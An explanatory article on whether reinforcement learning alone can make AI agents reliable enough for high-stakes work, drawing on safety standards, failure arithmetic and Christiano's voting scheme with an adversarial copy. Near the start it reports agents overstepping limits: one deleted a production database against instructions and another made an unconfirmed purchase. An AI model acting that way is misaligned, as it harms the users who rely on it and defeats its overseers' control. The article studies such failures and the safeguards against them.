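# Can reinforcement learning alone make AI reliable enough for high-stakes use?

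## What does the question mean, and where does it come from?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers use RL to train game-playing programs, robots, and language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by calling software tools. RL makes many of these systems fail less often. In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), asked whether RL could make failures so rare that developers would not need a separate, costly procedure to make systems more reliable.

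The answer matters most where a system acts without a person checking each step. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list incidents in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase the user had not confirmed. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work. The same agent working unattended may be unacceptable. If training alone could make failures rare enough, developers could hand over such work without paying for voting among several answers, monitoring or human review for as long as the system runs.

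Three claims are easy to confuse here: that RL improves reliability, that it improves it enough for a particular use, and that anyone could show that it had. Evidence for the first is easy to find but does little to settle the other two. For example, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, used RL to raise a language model's success rate on simulated office tasks from 51.7% to 60.8% of attempts, but the model still failed about two attempts in five.

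### How reinforcement learning works

A policy is the trained system viewed as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text or a call to a tool. Because actions are sampled from these probabilities, two runs on the same task can end differently. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy during training or testing. The overseer is the person, model or program that judges rollouts and so sets the reward, a number that training is meant to increase. A verifier is an overseer that consists of an automatic check.

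Li and colleagues' training is an example of the parts working together. Their agent talks to a simulated customer or employee who wants something, such as a refund or a change to an insurance claim, and uses tools to edit a company database. When the conversation ends, a verifier compares the database with the state the task required. The reward is 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise, so a single unwanted change to another record makes the reward 0.

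That strictness matters because RL can only reduce what the overseer counts as failure. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models and found that in 81% of them, the agent finished cleanly and made at least one change to the records. An overseer that checked only for those two signs would have rewarded that 81%.

Li and colleagues used a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. As *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) sets it out, the method samples a group of rollouts for the same task, scores each one, and compares each score with the group's average:

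$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage. The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Training makes the actions in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable.

Li and colleagues used groups of eight. If six of the eight succeed, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failure −1.73. If seven succeed, the failure gets −2.65. If all eight succeed, every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that such a group gives no gradient, or direction in which to change the policy, apart from a term that keeps the policy close to a reference version. The same happens when all eight fail. So this method learns little from a policy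 that hardly ever fails.

### Failure rates, pass@k and pass^k

The failure rate, written ε, is the probability that a system fails on one task, one step or one hour of use. A failure rate needs a unit, because 1% per step and 1% per task can describe very different systems. Reliability is one minus the failure rate, under stated conditions of use. People often count it in nines, so 99.9% is three nines.

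Two measures describe repeated attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k do. Yao and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k for work such as customer service. Pass@k suits code generation, where a developer can run tests on ten candidate programs and keep the one that works. A customer service agent has already issued the refund by the time anyone looks. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

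$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

With p = 0.9 and k = 10, pass@10 is all but certain and pass^10 is 35%.

In practice nobody knows p. Testers run each task n times, count c successes, and take the share of all k-sized subsets of those runs that contain only successes (for pass^k) or at least one success (for pass@k), then average over tasks:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

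The gap between pass@1 and pass@k shows how much a policy can do but does not do consistently. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), pass@k neither predicts nor bounds what further training can reach, so the gap does not measure how much RL can improve the policy. An unbroken run of successes also does not establish a true success rate of 100%, according to the same paper. For example, a policy that fails a task 5% of the time will still pass all 20 attempts in about 36% of 20-attempt tests.

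### How failures compound

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step fails independently with probability ε, and one failed step makes the whole task fail. The task then succeeds with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is close to $e^{-n\varepsilon}$ for small ε.

| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
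| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

To keep the failure rate of the whole task below some small δ, the failure rate per step has to be about δ/n, where n is the number of steps. For three nines (99.9% reliability) over 1,000 steps, that is 0.001/1,000, or about one failure in a million steps.

This arithmetic is too pessimistic for systems that can notice and repair their own errors, so ε is best read as the rate of unrepaired errors. Systems often fail to make these repairs, though. Li and colleagues sorted the failed attempts of 14 models by their most visible symptom. On average, 80% fell into a category where a tool returned an error, a precondition did not hold or a lookup found nothing, and the agent did not recover.

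### Random and systematic failures

A random failure happens on some attempts at an input but not others. For example, an agent might book the right hotel room 19 times, then copy the date wrong on the twentieth attempt. A systematic failure happens on nearly every attempt at the same input. If an agent misreads a clause of a refund policy, it will refuse the same legitimate refund each time someone reruns the request.

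Two models that Li and colleagues tested, on 507 tasks with 20 attempts each, show how different two systems with the same average can be:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt (pass@1) | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| At least one success in 20 (pass@20) | 71.0% | 93.9% |
| All 20 succeed (pass^20) | 46.9% | 17.6% |
| Tasks passed every time | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks passed sometimes | 129 | 408 |
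| Tasks never passed | 147 | 31 |

By these figures, roughly 70% of GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts were on tasks it never passed, against 14% for Kimi-K3. Astra's failures are mostly systematic and Kimi-K3's are mostly random. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an average success rate cannot distinguish systematic failures from random ones.

Applying the compounding formula to the average also gives a misleading result. Raising 58.3% to the twentieth power gives 0.002%, but Astra's measured pass^20 is 46.9%. The formula assumes that every task is equally hard, when many are easy for Astra and many are impossible.

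The distinction determines which remedies can work. A majority vote among several copies of a policy can correct a random failure, but if most copies make the same mistake, the vote will select it. Christiano treated inputs on which a policy nearly always fails as a separate problem, which he called security amplification.

Whether a failure is classed as random or systematic also depends on what counts as "the same input". In Li and colleagues' tests, the simulated customer's wording varied between attempts, so some failures that look random may be systematic reactions to a particular phrase. But some randomness persists even when the input is fixed. Rabanser and colleagues switched off random sampling wherever the models allowed it, and agents still often failed tasks they had solved on another run. Rounding differences in the hardware, which vary with server load, are one likely cause.

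### Average case, worst case and high stakes

A system's average-case performance is its expected score over the inputs it actually meets, and its worst-case performance is its score on the least favourable input it could meet. Training usually targets the average, but according to the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, this can fail to control the probability of rare events that do great harm. Tail risk is the part of expected harm that comes from these events. A policy that scores 1 on 999,999 tasks and 0 on one more averages 0.999999, whether the failure was a misspelt name or a wiped database.

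In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. He proposes judging a learning algorithm separately on the probability that it causes a catastrophe and the reward it collects if it does not, so that a high average reward cannot make up for a catastrophe.

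Whether good average behaviour is enough depends on the stakes. Christiano calls a setting low-stakes when people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour matters over a period that is long compared with the time it takes to gather new data and retrain. This holds when the most harm one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results, is small compared with the total value at stake.

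Imagine a shop whose agent can lose at most $50 per refund, handles 1,000 refunds a day, and goes back for retraining every week. The worst possible loss before a correction is $350,000. For a large retailer that is low stakes, and for a corner shop it clearly isn't. An agent with permission to delete the company's only copy of its records is in a high-stakes setting at any volume, because the first bad decision may do damage that no retraining can undo. (Low-stakes settings are not automatically safe either. Christiano notes that thousands of small decisions which nobody understands can add up to something terrible.)

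### Where the question comes from

Christiano came to reliability through a procedure, described in *Capability amplification* (2016), that combines many calls to a weaker policy into a slower, more capable system. In his example, the policy cannot determine whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams), then how much sugar (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble as salt.

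If each of the three replies is wrong 1% of the time and any error spoils the final answer, that answer is wrong about 3% of the time. Christiano's general version allows a full day for the procedure and assumes a policy that takes one second per call, which makes 86,400 calls in a row, and many more if copies run in parallel. Even if only one call in a million fails, a day of sequential calls has about an 8% chance of including at least one failure.

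The scheme then repeats. The slow combined system oversees and trains a new, fast policy, a person combines many calls to that policy, and so on. If every round multiplied the failure rate by ten, a policy that began at one failure in a million would fail more often than not after six rounds. So some part of the loop has to restore the reliability lost when calls are combined.

Later in October 2016, Christiano named this task reliability amplification. It means combining several calls to a system that usually works into one that fails much less often. He suggested having copies of the policy deliberate and vote, which takes more computation and thinking time, and said that pure RL training might already include a form of the same correction. If it does, and the correction is strong enough, the voting is unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to any policy that developers want to run without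 a second system monitoring it.

### What "RL alone" includes

"RL alone" means that developers train a policy by reinforcement learning (RL) and deploy it without adding voting, monitoring or human review. Any change they make to the reward, the objective or the training tasks counts as RL. For example, they may subtract a large penalty from the reward for every deleted record, optimise the worst tenth of outcomes instead of the mean, or fill the training set with situations that earlier versions got wrong.

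The choice of training tasks can affect reliability more than one might guess. Li and colleagues excluded tasks that the untrained policy already seemed to pass at least 90% of the time. This makes sense for raising average performance, since groups of rollouts on such tasks often contain no failure to learn from. But it also removes practice on the tasks where the policy needs only one or two more nines of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% or 99.9%.

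The definition excludes checks at run time. In Filan's 2022 interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler describes an experiment at the research group Redwood Research in which a language model had to continue stories without introducing any new injury to a character. A second model, a classifier, read each proposed sentence, and the system kept drawing new ones until the classifier accepted one. The team did not retrain the story-writing model, so any safety the system had came from the run-time filter. If the team had trained the story-writing model with RL, using the classifier's scores as the reward, and then run it without the classifier, that would have been RL alone.

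Ziegler also gives the practical reason for caring about this boundary. A good overseer may need many runs of an AI system or many people's time. That may be practical during training, but probably not for every action once the system is in use, so the trained policy has to get things right by itself almost every time. It may well do so by checking its own work. If RL has taught a policy to reread its answer before it finishes a rollout, that habit is part of the policy, so it counts as RL alone, though the longer rollouts take more compute.

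## How reliable must a system be when failures are grave?

How low a failure rate has to be depends on how often people use the system, how much harm one failure does, and how much harm they will accept. Let $H$ be the tolerable harm per year, $N$ the number of uses per year and $h$ the average harm per failure. The highest acceptable failure rate per use is then

$$\varepsilon_{\max} = \frac{H}{N \times h}.$$

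Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm per success. Setting a reliability target uses the same arithmetic in reverse, starting from the harm.

Developers can estimate $N$ and $h$, but $H$ is a choice. A hospital, a retailer and a regulator will choose different values, so no single failure rate defines "reliable enough" for all of them.

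### An agent that takes a million actions a day

Imagine an AI agent that takes a million consequential actions a day on customers' accounts, or 365 million a year. Its owner worries about three kinds of failure and sets a yearly limit on the expected harm from each:

| Failure | Harm per failure | Tolerable harm per year | Failures allowed | Highest failure rate per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
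| Wrong refund | $50 | $1 million | 20,000 a year | 1 in 18,000 |
| Customer's account lost for good | $10,000 | $1 million | 100 a year | 1 in 3.7 million |
| All the company's records lost | $1 billion | $10 million | 1 a century | 1 in 36.5 billion |

The figures are invented, although two state laws, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, also use $1 billion in damage as the threshold for catastrophic risk. The loosest limit in the table is two million times the strictest, for the same agent doing the same work.

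An overall failure rate cannot show whether the agent meets all three limits. Suppose it fails on one action in 100,000. It then meets the limit for refunds, even if every failure is a wrong refund. But it meets the last limit only if no more than one in 365,000 of those failures destroys the company's records. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave their safety score out of their overall reliability score, because averaging would hide rare catastrophes.

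The limits also tighten as use grows. If the agent's workload rises to ten million actions a day, every acceptable failure rate falls tenfold. A policy that was reliable enough in a pilot may not be a year later, even if it hasn't changed.

The formula treats a 1% chance of losing $1 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $10 million, but a company that would go bankrupt if it lost $1 billion should not. The formula also fails for the very worst outcomes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that if a deployment had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. The acceptable failure rate would then be zero, which no system can meet, so people would have to choose a tolerable probability directly or decide not to deploy.

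### Targets in established fields

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes a standard, IEC 61508, for electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe. It applies to safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Each function gets one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), and each level has two bands of failure rates. The bands below are those in IEC (1997):

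| Level | Probability of failure each time the function has to act | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

A function is "low demand" in the standard's 2010 edition if it has to act no more than once a year, according to Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026). Engineers use the first band for these functions and the second for those that have to act more often.

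The two bands look very different, but they roughly agree for a function that has to act once a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a failure probability of $10^{-5}$ per demand works out to about $1.1 \times 10^{-9}$ failures per hour. Quoting a number without its unit can therefore mislead by a factor of about 10,000. Secondary sources can be wrong even when they give the unit. Rabanser and colleagues list SIL 4 as a dangerous failure probability below $10^{-5}$, which is below the whole on-demand band. In the standard, $10^{-5}$ is the lowest on-demand failure probability that anyone may claim for a single system.

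The unit matters just as much for the imaginary agent. Losing one set of records per century is a failure rate of about $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, which falls in SIL 1, the least demanding level. The same rate is one failure in 36.5 billion actions, which sounds far beyond any engineering standard because the agent acts about 42,000 times an hour.

IEC counts only dangerous failures in these bands. If a safety valve closes unnecessarily, the plant loses production but nobody gets hurt. IEC (2003), the version of the standard for chemical plants and other process industries, has engineers specify a separate limit for such false alarms. By the same logic, an AI agent that refuses a legitimate refund fails at its task, but not dangerously.

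For large aeroplanes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the acceptable rate depend on severity. The table follows the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe:

| Severity | What counts | Upper limit on average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | About $10^{-3}$ |
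| Major | A significant reduction in safety margins, or physical distress that may include injuries | About $10^{-5}$ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew, or a large reduction in safety margins | About $10^{-7}$ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | About $10^{-9}$ |

The limit in the last row applies to each failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls, and not to the whole aeroplane. People often leave this out when they summarise the row as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

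The FAA traces the limit of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour to British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that hazards in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. That gave a limit of $10^{-7}$ per flight hour for all such hazards combined. Analysing every hazard to check the total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each one a hundredth of the total, or $10^{-9}$.

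If a failure can happen only during a particular phase of flight, such as landing, the FAA also requires manufacturers to assess the risk for that phase, without averaging in hours of cruising. An AI agent that is dangerous only when it migrates databases would need the same treatment, because averaging in a million harmless email replies would make it look safe.

Nuclear regulators base their limits on the risk of death. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that Britain treats a risk of death above $10^{-4}$ per plant-year as unacceptable and one below $10^{-6}$ as broadly acceptable. The lower limit is about $10^{-10}$ per hour. It is not directly comparable with the aviation figure, which is ten times higher, because the nuclear limit covers a whole plant and the aviation figure covers one failure condition out of perhaps a hundred.

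### Figures proposed for AI

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan make the most specific proposal for AI agents in *New Paper*, a 2026 essay about their study of agent reliability. They believe that autonomous work in high-stakes settings needs three to five nines, or 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. At that level, they argue, it would matter little that the few remaining failures were unpredictable. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it, partly because they expect each further nine to be about as hard to gain as the last.

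The range of three to five nines is a judgment, not a figure derived from a tolerable amount of harm. For the imaginary agent, three nines per action would mean 1,000 failures a day and five nines would mean ten. Five nines would meet the limit on wrong refunds, but three would not. If every failure lost a customer's account, even five nines would allow about 36 times too many failures. So the range is plausible for work in which most failures are minor or reversible, but much too loose where a large share of failures are grave and the agent acts often.

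Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have published a different kind of threshold. Under commitments made in Seoul in 2024, they state when a severe risk would become intolerable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that in practice they mostly use capability thresholds, which require the developer to add protections once a model can do certain dangerous things. These thresholds use capability as a proxy for the probability and severity of harm.

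AI developers often word their risk thresholds loosely. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks, for instance, refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) objects that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (in making biological weapons) identify the right concern but are not quantitative enough to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0% on whether it expresses risk tolerance as a quantified severity multiplied by a quantified probability. That framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probabilities for specific risks.

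The two US state laws also specify the harm per failure but not how often society will tolerate it. Anterola and colleagues report that both define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

Anterola and colleagues try to supply the missing numbers. For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their other inputs, such as how often attacks succeed, are illustrative assumptions. For biological weapons, they find too little evidence to support any number. Even a firm threshold of this sort would not give a failure rate for an agent, because it would limit the harm people can do by misusing a model, and a model can greatly help criminals without failing at a task.

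The European Union's AI Act addresses the subject more directly but also sets no numerical threshold. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. The article also lists redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to make a system robust.

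These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from August 2, 2028 to AI inside products that EU safety law already covers.

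### Human performance as a yardstick

One way to set a reliability standard without choosing a number is to require an AI system to do at least as well as the people it replaces. Driving is the usual example, because people accept its risks every day and governments count the deaths.

IEC 61508 similarly defines tolerable risk as risk that is acceptable in a given context, based on the current values of society. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, applies this definition to road deaths. At the time, more than 5,000 people died on German roads each year, so a person's annual risk was about 1 in 15,000. People kept driving, which suggests that in some sense they accepted the risk. But if that made the risk tolerable, police campaigns against bad driving would go against society's values, and every country's roads would count as safe no matter how many people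 died on them. People may live with a risk on the roads that they wouldn't accept from a new machine.

Even so, the figure gives a sense of scale. If the average person spent an hour a day in traffic, a 1 in 15,000 yearly risk of death would be about one death per 5.5 million hours, or $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. A policy that made one driving decision per second would make about 20 billion decisions in that time. If every serious mistake were fatal, it would have to get all but one of them right to match the human record.

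People achieve this even though they miss signs and misjudge distances. Most of their errors never become crashes, because they slow down when something ahead looks odd and other drivers get out of the way. It is therefore a mistake to compare a model's accuracy at recognising objects with the human death rate. A fair comparison uses crash rates for both, over similar roads and distances.

The choice of baseline can also change the target considerably. An average that includes drunk and exhausted drivers is easier to beat than the record of sober, rested ones. Frontier AI developers face the same problem when they measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that developers use different baselines, including human performance, and warns that this inconsistency complicates risk management.

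An agent can also match the human error rate and still make more mistakes in total if it handles more tasks. Suppose clerks handle 1,000 refunds a day and get 1% wrong. They make ten mistakes a day, while an agent with the same error rate that handles a million refunds a day makes 10,000.

Cars running the same policy also make more similar mistakes than human drivers, whose bad habits differ. If the policy mishandles a new road layout, every car that passes that morning can make the same mistake.

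### Dividing a target among components

A reliability target for a whole system is rarely right for each of its parts. If the failure of any one part is enough to cause an accident, the parts' failure rates add up, so each part must be more reliable than the whole, which is why the British regulators divided their limit by 100. If an accident requires several parts to fail together, and they fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply, so each part can be much less reliable than the whole.

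Chemical plants rely on layers of protection whose failure probabilities multiply. An ordinary control system keeps temperature and pressure within range. Alarms, automatic shutdown systems and relief valves back it up, with evacuation plans if everything else fails. IEC (2003) tells designers not to assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. At that rate, an owner who will tolerate one explosion in 10,000 years needs safeguards that stop all but about one in 900 of the dangerous control failures. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level*, which reproduces IEC's explanation, describes how to derive a safeguard's required probability of failure on demand from how often it has to act and how many accidents are tolerable.

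Several safeguards can together provide the required reliability. The IEC allows a SIL 2 system and a SIL 1 system to be combined in place of a SIL 3 system. At the lowest reliability each level permits, the SIL 2 system fails once in 100 demands and the SIL 1 system once in ten, so both fail on the same demand once in 1,000, which is the SIL 3 limit.

The IEC advises process plants to avoid relying on a single extremely reliable safeguard (a SIL 4 function) where reasonably practicable, because such reliability is hard to achieve and to maintain over a plant's life. It tells them to consider redesigning the process or adding another layer of protection instead.

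The same arithmetic applies to the imaginary agent, whose limit for losing all the company's records was one in 36.5 billion actions. Suppose a permission system blocks mass deletions but misses one in 1,000, and a person reviews whatever gets through and also misses one in 1,000. If their misses are independent, only one attempted deletion in a million succeeds. The agent can then attempt a mass deletion once in 36,500 actions, or about 27 times a day, and the company still meets its target.

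An agent at that level would be 99.997% reliable against this failure, which is within the range that Rabanser and colleagues propose. So three to five nines may be enough for an agent behind good safeguards, even when a failure of the whole system would be catastrophic.

### Shared causes of failure

All of this assumes that the agent and the two safeguards fail independently. Suppose instead that in 1% of the cases where the agent attempts a mass deletion, the same cause also defeats both safeguards. For example, someone may have mislabelled the live database as a test copy, and the agent, the permission system and the reviewer all rely on the label. Those cases alone would cause one disaster in 3.65 million actions, or one every three or four days, which is 10,000 times the limit. Making the safeguards better at catching other errors would hardly change this rate.

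Safety engineers look for causes that can make several parts fail together. The IEC warns that in a chemical plant, the sort of blockage that plugs a relief valve may also plug the shutdown system's sensors. The FAA's list for aircraft includes a lost power supply, a sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in the original requirements. If a manufacturer cannot show that failures are independent, the FAA treats them as a single failure.

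AI safeguards are especially prone to this problem if developers build them from similar parts. A reviewing model built on the same base model as the agent may misread a sentence in the same way the agent does. Human review may not be independent either, because a reviewer who sees only the agent's summary of its plan will miss whatever the agent has misunderstood.

### What RL alone gives up

If a developer relies on RL alone, no permission system or reviewer can block an attempted mass deletion, so the agent must meet the full limit of one in 36.5 billion by itself. That limit is a million times stricter than the one for an agent with two independent safeguards, and meeting it requires six more nines of reliability.

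A policy that learned during training to check its own work may well fail less often. But the same network does the work and the checking, so a misunderstanding can easily affect both. The developer therefore cannot treat the check as a separate safeguard and estimate the system's failure rate by multiplying the policy's error rate by the check's miss rate.

Aviation rules would exclude a lone policy from some jobs, however low its measured failure rate, because the FAA does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe. The FAA assumes that every part will fail at some point. It makes an exception only for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree simply would not happen, and it forbids manufacturers from using probabilities to make that case.

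IEC is more permissive and lets a single system carry even a SIL 4 function if analysis and testing have explicitly demonstrated the target, or if its components have a long record in similar conditions and there is enough data on hardware failures. The imaginary agent's limit of one disaster per century is only SIL 1 when converted to an hourly rate, so the standard's numerical bands don't rule out a single system. But the evidence is hard to provide, because IEC accepts numerical predictions only for hardware failures and relies on qualitative judgment for design mistakes, and a trained policy's errors are much more like design mistakes than hardware failures.

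Developers who use RL alone can still reduce the harm each failure does. If the company keeps daily backups, losing its records might cost $100,000 of repeated work instead of $1 billion. If it still tolerates $10 million of harm a year, it could accept 100 such failures a year, or one in 3.7 million actions, which is 10,000 times as many as it could accept without backups. This works only if the agent cannot delete the backups too.

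## What does it cost to add reliability with redundant copies?

Backups make each failure less harmful. Failures also become rarer when a system runs several copies of a policy and follows the majority, but each extra copy requires more compute.

Suppose three copies each fail on a fraction ε of tasks, and their failures are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies fail, which has a probability of

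$$3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon^3 = 3\varepsilon^2-2\varepsilon^3.$$

Using three copies cuts a failure rate of 1% per task to about 0.03%, at three times the cost. The table shows what happens with more copies. The last column covers the case where a tenth of each copy's failures (0.1% of all tasks) happen in every copy at once.

| Copies | Failure rate if failures are independent | Failure rate if a tenth of failures are shared |
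|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 800 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 13 | 1 in 61 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

If the copies fail independently, each extra pair cuts the failure rate by a factor of roughly 30. Thirteen copies that each destroyed the company's records once in 100 actions would then meet even the imaginary agent's limit of one such loss in 36.5 billion actions. If the copies share some failures, the rate never falls below one in 1,000, so going from three copies to thirteen more than quadruples the bill but removes only about a fifth of the remaining failures.

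The formula also assumes that ε is the same for every input. If a policy fails 60% of the time on some input, a vote among three copies fails 65% of the time, and a vote among five fails 68%.

### Christiano's scheme

Counting votes is easy when a task has one correct answer. But two sensible replies to an angry customer will rarely match word for word. Christiano's 2016 scheme for reliability amplification therefore has the copies discuss their options before they vote. It treats an unreliable policy as a lottery that produces a well-behaved agent with probability 1 − ε and an adversary with probability ε. The simplest version handles a single decision:

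1. Draw three agents from the policy.
2. Let them talk for a while, then have each propose an action.
3. Have each agent approve whichever of the three proposals it finds acceptable.
4. Pick at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

If all three agents are good, the action will be too. If two or three are adversaries, the scheme fails, but the probability of that is only about 3ε². The hard case is a single adversary, which has probability about 3ε. Picking a proposal at random would then choose the adversary's a third of the time, giving an overall failure rate of about ε, no better than using one agent. The scheme helps only if good agents can recognise good proposals better than chance. If they let the adversary's proposal through in one of every 30 single-adversary cases, the failure rate falls to about a tenth of ε when ε is small.

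Redundant copies add reliability only if good agents can reach a consensus. Christiano imagines a task with 99 good answers and one bad one, and a policy that picks among all 100 at random. Three copies will usually give three different answers. If the copies with good answers can't recognize other good answers, the bad one looks like just another disagreement, and no scheme can get the failure rate below 1%.

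The agents also need roughly equal abilities. An adversary that is much cleverer than the others may persuade them to adopt a terrible plan. Even if that fails, it may steer them towards whichever of their own two proposals has a flaw they can't see.

Tasks with many steps also need a shared plan. Suppose three agents are designing a database and each has a different layout in mind. If the system votes for the first agent's opening move, it commits to that agent's layout. If that agent fails later, the others can't take over because they don't know its plan. Christiano's scheme therefore requires the agents to work out a joint plan that any of them could continue. This discussion takes time that the agents could have spent on the task, so the scheme uses more than the threefold compute of a simple vote.

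### The objection about difficult inputs

Readers of the proposal objected that voting makes failure more likely on any input where the agent usually fails. They also pointed out that three identical agents can't usefully check each other. Christiano agreed that the method works only if the copies fail independently. His definition requires a good agent to behave well on every input, and he left it to security amplification to handle inputs that cause most copies to fail.

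The reply is consistent, but it limits the scheme to random failures. One reader went further and asked why an agent that behaves well on every input would ever fail. Random sampling is one reason. On most of Li and colleagues' tasks, for example, Kimi-K3 passed some attempts and failed others. Voting would help only on the tasks it passed more than half the time.

Later experiments have confirmed the readers' worry. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared single answers from small language models with a majority vote over many samples, and found that voting lowered accuracy on most of the hard science problems. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to return that answer. Neither agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty as it wrote them identified the problems where voting helped. On questions that only require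 recalling a fact, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that voting over 8, 16, 32 or 64 samples made no meaningful difference.

### When the gains outrun the losses

Christiano wanted to alternate reliability amplification with capability amplification, which makes a system more capable but less reliable. Suppose a round of reliability amplification divides the failure rate by $R$ and loses $\Delta$ units of capability, while a round of capability amplification multiplies the failure rate by $R'$ and gains $\Delta'$ units. Some mixture of the two improves both capability and reliability if

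$$\frac{\Delta'}{\log R'} > \frac{\Delta}{\log R}.$$

The left side is the capability gained per unit of reliability given up, and the right side is the capability lost in restoring that unit.

For example, suppose a capability round gains three units and makes failures ten times as common, while a reliability round loses one unit and cuts the failure rate to a third. Two capability rounds and five reliability rounds then gain one unit overall and cut the failure rate to 100/243, or about 41%, of what it was. The plan would not work if each reliability round only halved the failure rate, because three reliability rounds would cancel the gain from one capability round and still leave failures 25% more common than at the start.

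In the best case, where good agents always reach the right consensus, voting cuts the failure rate from ε to about 3ε², and the condition is easy to meet once ε is small enough. A single vote would cut a failure rate of one in a million to about three in a trillion, and five tenfold losses in reliability would raise it only to about three in ten million. Christiano expected voting to reduce the failure rate only by a constant factor in practice. He thought it quite plausible, but far from certain, that the condition would hold. The condition is also hard to test because capability has no agreed unit.

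### Christiano's overhead budget

In 2017 Christiano set out how much extra compute a complete training scheme of this kind could use:

$$\text{overhead} = \text{training slowdown} + \frac{\text{overseer calls}}{\text{policy calls}} \times \frac{\text{cost of an overseer call}}{\text{cost of a policy call}}.$$

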